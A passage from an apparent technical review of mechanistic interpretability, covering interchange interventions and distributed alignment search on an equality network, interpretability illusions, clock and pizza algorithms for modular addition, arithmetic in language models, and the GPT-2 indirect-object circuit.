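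3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. The first hidden layer is now (0, 0, 0, 0), so y = 0 and the answer is "same".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. B₁ takes its source value, "same", B₂ keeps its base value, also "same", and C comes out as "same". The two levels agree.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two levels agree. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it can distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. Correct sums are no evidence for this hypothesis, since adding the last two numbers first would give the same totals. To test it, an experimenter can run the network on 1, 3 and 5 and overwrite the neuron thought to hold the first subtotal with its value from a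 run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 5 = 14.

The hand-built equality network scores 100%. Its output, y, depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, each of which is 0 or 1 on any input. y is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ. After a whole pair of neurons is swapped between inputs, each sum is still 0 or 1, so the network always matches the algorithm.

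Selecting by correlation would have picked out a different neuron, g₃ in the second hidden layer. It equals h₁ + h₂, so it is 0 whenever the first pair is the same and 1 whenever it differs, and a researcher could read B₁ from it without error. But if we use the base input (1, 0, 1, 1) again and overwrite only g₃ with 0, its value when the first pair is the same, the output becomes 1 ("different"), while the algorithm predicts "same". This happens because g₃ is only one of the effects of B₁. The neurons g₁ and g₂ also depend on the first pair, and overwriting g₃ doesn't change them.

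A perfect score on interchange interventions doesn't show that the network has already computed B₁ at the chosen site, which may only hold the information needed to compute it. If the experimenter swaps the inputs x₁ and x₂ instead of h₁ and h₂, the network and the algorithm agree just as well, because swapping both objects also swaps the relation between them.

### A state that no input produces

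Since h₁ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ is ReLU(x₂ − x₁), no input can make both positive. An experimenter can still set both to 1 and leave h₃ and h₄ at 0. Under the map, h₁ = h₂ means the first pair is the same and h₃ = h₄ means the second pair is the same, so the algorithm predicts "same". But the network's second hidden layer is (2, 0, 2, 0), and y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different".

A researcher who tests one neuron at a time can easily create this state by accident. They might run the network on (1, 0, 1, 1) and patch in only h₂ from an input that begins with 0, 1. Both values come from real inputs, but no input produces the pair (1, 1). The researcher might then conclude that the network doesn't follow the algorithm, although it does on all sixteen inputs and on every swap of a whole pair.

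The mismatch comes from the map, which counts B₁ as "same" when h₁ = h₂. Suppose it instead counts B₁ as "same" when h₁ + h₂ = 0. The two rules agree on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only states that inputs produce, so recordings of ordinary runs cannot distinguish them. They disagree on (1, 1), where the new rule predicts the output correctly. The new rule also fails if the experimenter sets the neurons to sufficiently extreme values. With h₁ at 200, h₃ at 1 and the others at 0, both pairs count as different, so the answer should be "same", but y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01.

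Geiger, Harding and Icard deal with this by restricting which interventions count. Their definition covers values that a group of neurons takes on when the network processes some input, and *Causal Abstraction* leaves the map undefined for all other values. The state (1, 1) then has no translation, so it isn't a counterexample. This restriction is reasonable if the question is what the network does in normal use, but it gives no guarantee about the many published experiments that put neurons into states no input produces.

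Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions easily push activations outside their natural range. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that coordinate swaps eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. In the equality network, the natural states of h₁ and h₂ are three corners of a square, with (1, 1) missing.

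They also tested three methods that researchers use on real models. One adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. Another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third is a version of distributed alignment search, which will be needed for the trained equality network. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

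A state outside the natural range can still be harmless. The change may have no effect on the next layer, or the new state may fall on the same side of every boundary that matters for the answer. The change becomes a problem when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs. They build a small classifier and add the average difference between class A and class B to class-B activations. The label flips to A, as intended, but in one of the two cases the whole score comes from a neuron that never fires on a natural input of either class. The experiment then seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, but it relies on a route that the network never uses for class A. The example is a bit contrived, since the average of its two class-A inputs wouldn't be classified as A either. The same classifier also shows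 that an intervention that had looked fine can change the answer to a third class when a different context is added downstream.

As a partial remedy, they train the alignment between a network and an algorithm with a penalty on patched activations that stray from the average of natural activations with the intended values. On a synthetic task, this cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The alignments also transferred better to classes left out of training. The penalty reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell them apart.

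### A trained network and a rotated map

Training rarely produces anything as tidy as h₁ and h₂. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the same task, with random vectors as objects instead of 0s and 1s. The network solved the task perfectly, even on vectors it had never seen. But they looked for one group of neurons that behaved like B₁ and another that behaved like B₂, and didn't find a good match.

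A smaller network in the same paper shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, p and q, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. The hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This works on all four inputs. On (0, 1) the neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60. On (1, 1) they are at 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88.

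Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds p. Patching h₁ from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should then turn the answer to "true". The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network does keep p and q apart, though, along directions that are at an angle to the neurons:

p = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

q = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Swapping the value along the first direction and leaving the second unchanged gives the right answer. Each neuron is now part of both variables, so no division of the neurons into separate groups could have captured them.

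Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. In the equality network it works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm, and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
2. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, which amounts to a new set of axes.
3. It runs a base input and a source input, and rotates both activation vectors.
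4. It replaces the coordinates assigned to B₁ in the base vector with the source's coordinates, rotates the result back, and lets the run continue.
5. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights don't change.
6. After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy with the final rotation.

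These are the results for the first hidden layer, where guessing would score about 0.50:

| Alignment | B₁ and B₂ | B₁ alone | Identity of the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, best setting | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS directions | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Brute-force search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

With sixteen neurons in the layer, DAS reached 0.88 using one dimension for each variable and 1.00 using eight for each, which divides the entire layer between them. In the second hidden layer, the score for B₁ and B₂ was between 0.51 and 0.67, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two relations, as the hand-built network does.

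These figures are on the favourable side because they are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps that DAS trained on. The brute-force search tried only sliding windows of neurons, so a scattered group might have done better. Even with these limitations, the gap between 0.60 and 1.00 is large.

The blind spot is more serious, because the rotated coordinates for B₁ might hold just the two objects and not the relation between them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the B₁ subspace to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself, as the algorithm requires.

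The same check had a different result in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, and the proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an accuracy of 1.00. But the second rotation recovered the identity of the first word from this subspace with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, and the subspace consisted of two word identities side by side. Swapping both identities also changes whether one word entails the other, so the perfect score did not show whether the subspace encoded the entailment relation itself or only the two words.

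They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, to see how much it would find in networks that hadn't learned the task. In small networks, accuracy stayed at chance. They take this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but that holds only for the smaller networks. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-dimensional input, accuracy rose, because DAS found directions that steered the network even though it had no solution to the task.

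So the number of dimensions matters, and in the original method the researcher must choose it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. Grant and colleagues were using this version when they found activations outside the natural range.

### A direction that opens an unused route

A rotation that passes the interchange test may still have found something other than the network's own variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the neurons and the output are

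h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal goes through h₃. The first neuron also holds x, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 2, and the experimenter patches in values from a run on 6. Patching either h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, because h₁ has an outgoing weight of 0 and h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes does change it. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so this patch adds 2 to each neuron. The hidden layer goes from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

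The patch used the variation in a disconnected neuron to switch on a dormant one, while h₃, which carries the signal in a normal run, stayed at 2 throughout. The direction's value still varies perfectly with x, and patching it changes the output exactly as it would if the direction carried the input.

An MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, after which the model must give the other. The model uses the position of the repeated name, and earlier work had traced the position signal to attention heads, with no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this position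 in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average.

| Patch | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All of the layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
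| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, although patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference. The whole-layer patch moves the MLP into a state it takes on naturally, where the dormant part is still inactive, while the one-direction patch creates a new state. The residual-stream direction, in contrast, keeps nearly all its effect without the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine success for DAS.

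The experiment establishes that the MLP direction has a causal effect in the patched run, but not that it is part of the position variable the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues expect most MLPs that lie between two communicating components to contain a direction like this. They suggest that such directions also explain why small changes to a layer's weights can edit a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store that fact.

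Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because good explanations would also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection is reasonable for the three-neuron network, and the original paper partly concedes it. If you rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes the place of h₃, and the other two directions become the disconnected and dormant pair. Nothing in that network makes one description the true one. The objection is harder to defend for GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. The low figure for the whole MLP also doesn't depend on how anyone trained a direction.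 In any case, removing the disconnected part and patching again takes little computation and clearly separates the two directions in the table.

### Maps without limits

A rotation is a fairly simple kind of map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under certain assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Roughly, the assumptions are that the network gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. Causal abstraction with unlimited maps therefore can't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

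Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a circuit that does the equality task using two intermediate variables. D₁ encodes whether the first two inputs are equal. D₂ encodes the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. Overwriting D₁ doesn't change the output, because it depends only on D₂.

But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair is the same, so a researcher can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as whether D₁ equals D₂. Under that map, the three-step algorithm fits the circuit perfectly, and B₁ is a cause of the answer even though D₁ on its own has no effect. To set B₁ to "different" without disturbing B₂, the researcher has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

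The theorem matters for parthood because the map determines the parts of a variable. In the hand-built network, B₂ consists of h₃ and h₄, which receive only the second pair. In the circuit, it consists of D₁ and D₂, even though D₁ is unrelated to the second pair. With no limit on maps, almost any collection of neurons could count as the parts of almost any variable.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the grounds that the next layer can probably easily use any information a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. However, some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols do use a non-linear encoding, storing each symbol's position in the size of its vector and its identity in the vector's direction. *Causal Abstraction*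 warns that a strict linear rule could exclude such real structure. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy.

Others have proposed to admit only "natural" groupings of a system's states, or to start from an independent theory of what the states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm but set a stricter standard for explanation. A map from a network to an algorithm should also predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the map. Similarly, if a child uses B₁ and B₂ to solve the equality task with shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such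 as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

This requirement is demanding, but it bears directly on the problem, since there is no reason to expect a map tailored to one set of inputs to work on another. It is also a reason to treat the trained equality network's score of 1.00 as provisional. The network itself handled new objects, but the score comes from the same swaps that were used to fit the rotation.

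## A modular addition network: an answer summed from periodic terms

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as a clock wraps around at 12. With a modulus of 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights and activations how it gets the answer.

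The input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. At the equals sign, it produces a score (logit) for each of the 113 candidate answers c, and the candidate with the highest score is its answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

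### Adding by rotating

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle exactly k times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrapping around takes care of itself. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a lookup table that gives each token its first vector, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) at the token a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) at the token b, for each of a few frequencies.
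2. The attention heads carry these values to the equals sign. Together, the heads and the MLP multiply them to get

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights turn these two values into a number for each candidate c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. The same weights add up the results for all the frequencies.

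The third step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights. The second step is harder because it requires multiplying two activations together. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies whatever it copies by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the weight on the token a is roughly 0.5 plus a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb), with a similar sine term, so the head multiplies what it copies from a by a quantity that depends on b. The other two heads mostly make the encodings larger.

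Take a modulus of 7, with a = 3 and b = 5. At frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The second step gives

cos(w(a+b)) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78

which is the position of 1 on the circle. The candidates then score as follows, if both frequencies have equal weight:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
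| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. Adding the second frequency raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers theirs to 0.40, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

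This matters more with a larger modulus. With a modulus of 113 and frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, barely below the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting points, and these use three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

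### Factors, neurons and summands

The identity in the second step makes it look as though cos(wa) is a piece of cos(w(a+b)). But an equation relates values and says nothing about where they are. In the network, cos(wa) is in the embedding at the token a, while cos(w(a+b)) is in the MLP at the equals sign, and attention is the only route between them. Nanda and colleagues blocked that route by setting the heads' output to zero. The network's loss, which is near 0 when it confidently gives the right answer and about 4.7 when it guesses evenly among 113 candidates, rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 24.3. The encoded inputs are therefore causes of the product terms. (This was a blunt experiment, since it cut off all the frequencies at once. The evidence for individual frequencies comes from the weights.)

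The MLP neurons are related to the product terms differently. No single neuron has to equal cos(w(a+b)). Instead, there is a direction across the 512 neurons for each cosine and each sine, ten directions in all. For frequency 14, the weighted sum of the neurons along the cosine direction is approximately

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 44.1 cos(w(a+b))

Raising the activation of a neuron with a non-zero weight in this direction immediately changes the sum, so the neuron is part of it. The label cos(w(a+b)) describes the sum only approximately. A single cosine explains 93.2% of the variance in this sum, and up to 98.2% for the other directions. The part of the sum that the cosine doesn't explain also comes from those neurons.

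In the last step, "contribution" can refer either to the activity of the neurons, which is a cause of the score, or to a term in the score, which is a part of it. Suppose the modulus-7 network has a group of neurons for frequency 2. Setting those neurons to zero lowers the right answer's score from 2 to 1 once the output weights are applied, and an experimenter could prevent the drop by writing the old score back in. Deleting the frequency-2 term from the score also lowers it from 2 to 1, but an experimenter couldn't prevent this drop, because terms of 1 and 0 can't add up to 2.

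A score can also be split by neuron, into 512 terms that are each one neuron's activity times its output weight, plus a small amount that bypasses the MLP. Splitting by frequency is preferable because most of the neurons also group by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in activity. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 have output weights that consist almost entirely of frequency-14 waves. Each frequency term in the score therefore has its own group of causes one step earlier. The other 79 neurons fit this pattern less well.

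The wrong set of waves can hide such a pattern. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks trained on modular multiplication need all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this conclusion to the use of waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if you replace each number with its logarithm. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so 3 has logarithm 1 and 5 has logarithm 5. These add up to 6, which wraps around to 0, the logarithm of 1, and 3 × 5 = 15 is indeed 1 modulo 7. With waves defined on the logarithms, only a few frequencies matter, and the neurons fall into clean groups.

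The frequencies in the addition network also show that features can be correlated without being directly linked. Ideally, the cosine and sine at frequency 14 identify a + b modulo 113 exactly, as do those at frequency 35, so either pair predicts the other perfectly. But the two groups of neurons are in the same layer, with no connections between them, and neither is part of the other. They vary together because both depend on a and b.

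### Keeping and removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by keeping or removing the chosen frequencies at two sites:

| Intervention | Site | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies | Scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | MLP neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | MLP neurons | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. In the four other networks, removing all the chosen frequencies from the scores gave losses of 6.5 to 11, worse than guessing. Keeping only those frequencies gave a loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, lower than the intact networks' loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

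The interventions on the scores edit the sum directly, so they show which summands the right answer depends on but not what produced them. The interventions on the MLP edit the causes of these summands, so they are the evidence that the summands come from those ten directions.

Also, only the MLP edit can be made during a single run. To isolate a frequency in the scores, Nanda and colleagues collected the scores for all 12,769 pairs and decomposed the whole table into waves, so the amount they removed from the run on 3 + 5 depended on the scores in other runs. This is still a reasonable way to study the function a network computes.

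Removing the other frequencies improved the loss, so part of a score can work against the right answer. This was especially true early in training. The network first memorised its training pairs, then built up the periodic terms between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. During that time, its loss on new pairs stayed flat because the memorised part of the scores outweighed the periodic terms, but the loss computed from the periodic terms alone had already begun to fall. The sudden improvement on new pairs, known as grokking, came when training shrank the memorised part.

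### Clock and pizza

Other networks reach the same answers through different intermediate features. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the procedure described above, which they call the "clock". A network whose attention weights they had fixed to be equal learned a different procedure, which they call the "pizza". Fixed attention can only add, so it can't supply the products that the clock uses.

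The pizza starts from the same circle. The network then averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This point has half the angle it should. The ReLU neurons double the angle by way of absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

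which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With a modulus of 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. In the clock, frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases. In the pizza it gives 1, 0.62 and 0.22, because the midpoint of 2 and 6 is close to the centre of the circle, where the angle is hard to read.

Both networks reached 100% accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues used other tests to tell them apart. First, they kept only some of the circles in the embedding. With three circles, the clock network stayed at 100% and the pizza network got 91.4%. With one circle, the pizza network fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the extra factor. They also compared how small changes in each of the two encodings affect the scores. The effects were nearly identical in the pizza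 network (99% similarity), which depends only on the sum of the encodings, but not in the clock network (33%).

The two procedures also relate the inputs to the intermediate features differently. The pizza's midpoint is the sum of a vector that depends only on a and a vector that depends only on b, so each vector is a part of it. The clock's product terms have no such parts, because their factors are multiplied, not added. In both networks, the encodings at the input tokens are causes of the intermediate features.

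The clock and pizza networks may differ less than they seem to. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reanalyses the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues released. It finds that the clock network has the same disc of points inside the circle as the pizza network, and that its scores also depend on a − b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. This needn't conflict with the earlier findings. In terms of causal abstraction, a simple model whose only intermediate variable is the position of a + b on a circle could fit both networks, while a model that also includes the midpoint would fit only some of them.

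### Arithmetic in language models

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides researchers who study addition in language models into those who find an algorithm like the clock and those who find a collection of rules of thumb.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. About 200 MLP neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to get the answers right. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, such as when the first number is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest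 score because many small boosts add up. If a second neuron favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts, and a third neuron could raise 158 above the other two.

Each boost is a neuron's activity times a fixed output vector. As in the modular network, the neuron's activity is a cause of the score, and the resulting vector is a term in the running total. But most language models, unlike Nanda's network, rescale the running total before they compute the scores. The size of a neuron's boost to a score then depends on everything else in the total, so the boost is only approximately a summand.

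Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed all the neurons that follow one type of rule. Average accuracy fell 29 points from 95% on prompts where the rule applied, and fell less on other prompts. In the second, they used the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model would rely on to answer it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons tied to rules that didn't apply.

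Both results show that the neurons are causes of correct answers, but they are weaker evidence that the rules describe what the neurons do. The researchers chose the types of rule from activity patterns, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap passed a threshold of 0.6. By that standard, 91% of the important neurons follow at least one rule.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They found that the vector for a number a between 0 and 99 is roughly a combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it circles while also moving along a line.

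To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Patching in the full activation raised it by 8.34, while a fit of the same size that used powers of the number instead of waves raised it by only 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including division, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the same size, so it probably isn't the model's complete representation of numbers.

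Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores. The evidence is good for the start and end of this process, since neurons in the earlier MLPs respond mostly to a and b separately, and those in the later MLPs mostly to a + b. But Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the multiplication. Without evidence of that step, the name "clock" is premature, because the pizza algorithm also starts with circles for a and b and ends with one for a + b.

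The rules and the helix may largely be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 as a + b increases tracks the last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a rule about remainders. A slow wave with period 100 is high over one range of answers and low over another, much like a rule about ranges. They accept that models use waves but think waves are only part of how models add. A neuron that fires when the answer is between 150 and 180 must get information about the answer from somewhere, possibly from a helix for the result. The real disagreement is whether later neurons read a shared intermediate value for a + b, or many neurons each work from a and b directly.

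No published experiment seems to have tested the two accounts against each other on this point. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a finding that models are more accurate when the waves in their output representation are cleaner, but this correlation fits both accounts.

Models may not all add numbers the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) covers models trained on addition from scratch. If a number spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, and it learns circular representations. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns varies randomly with the training method. Both Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark used single-token numbers.

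## Naming the indirect object in GPT-2: parts that replace one another

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does it and found that 26 of its 144 attention heads account for most of its performance on the task.

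They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of about 80%. Its figure is presumably lower because the right name has to score higher than every other word, not just "John".

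### Seven classes of heads

One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The heads do roughly this. At each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every earlier token. It then copies information mostly from the tokens that match best, and researchers say it attends to those tokens.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
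|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to find "went", and also write where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the last token, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
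| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to raise the score of "Mary", mostly when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") carry both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

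logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position and name variables are each 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it points to Mary, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. When both were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The effects of position and name add up, but that doesn't show that the heads write a sum of a position vector and a name vector, because the experiment replaced the heads' whole output and measured the result several layers later.

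### Testing one route

Ordinary patching can't show that one head acts on another directly, because changing a head may change every later layer. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a route. To test whether an S-inhibition head acts on the name movers' queries, for example, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both runs.
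2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except the S-inhibition head, which gets its output from the altered prompt. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only those queries with the recorded ones, and let everything after them recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

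Suppose head A outputs 2, head C copies A, and head B reads the sum of A and C, which is 4. On the altered prompt, A outputs 0. Patching A in the ordinary way lowers B's input to 0, because C falls to 0 too. Path patching holds C at 2, so B's input falls only to 2. This drop of 2 is the effect of A on B that doesn't pass through C. Path patching doesn't fix the MLPs, so a "direct" route is one that passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through an MLP.

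Four heads had a large effect on the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the routes from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads are therefore causes of the name movers' activity in later layers. Both classes of head are also parts of the mechanism for the task, a relation that each head has to the whole process leading from the prompt to the answer rather than to another head.

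### Three standards for membership

Path patching finds candidates, but it doesn't show that the list is right. Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on prompts with three unrelated names reduced the logit difference by 0.46, to 87% of its original value.

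*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses. If you remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, the two should still perform alike. If the model does much better, it has something the circuit lacks. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they picked heads one by one to widen the gap, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

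*Minimality* requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads such that removing the head changes the result once that set is gone. All 26 heads met this criterion, but the threshold was low. The weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by about 1% of its original value.

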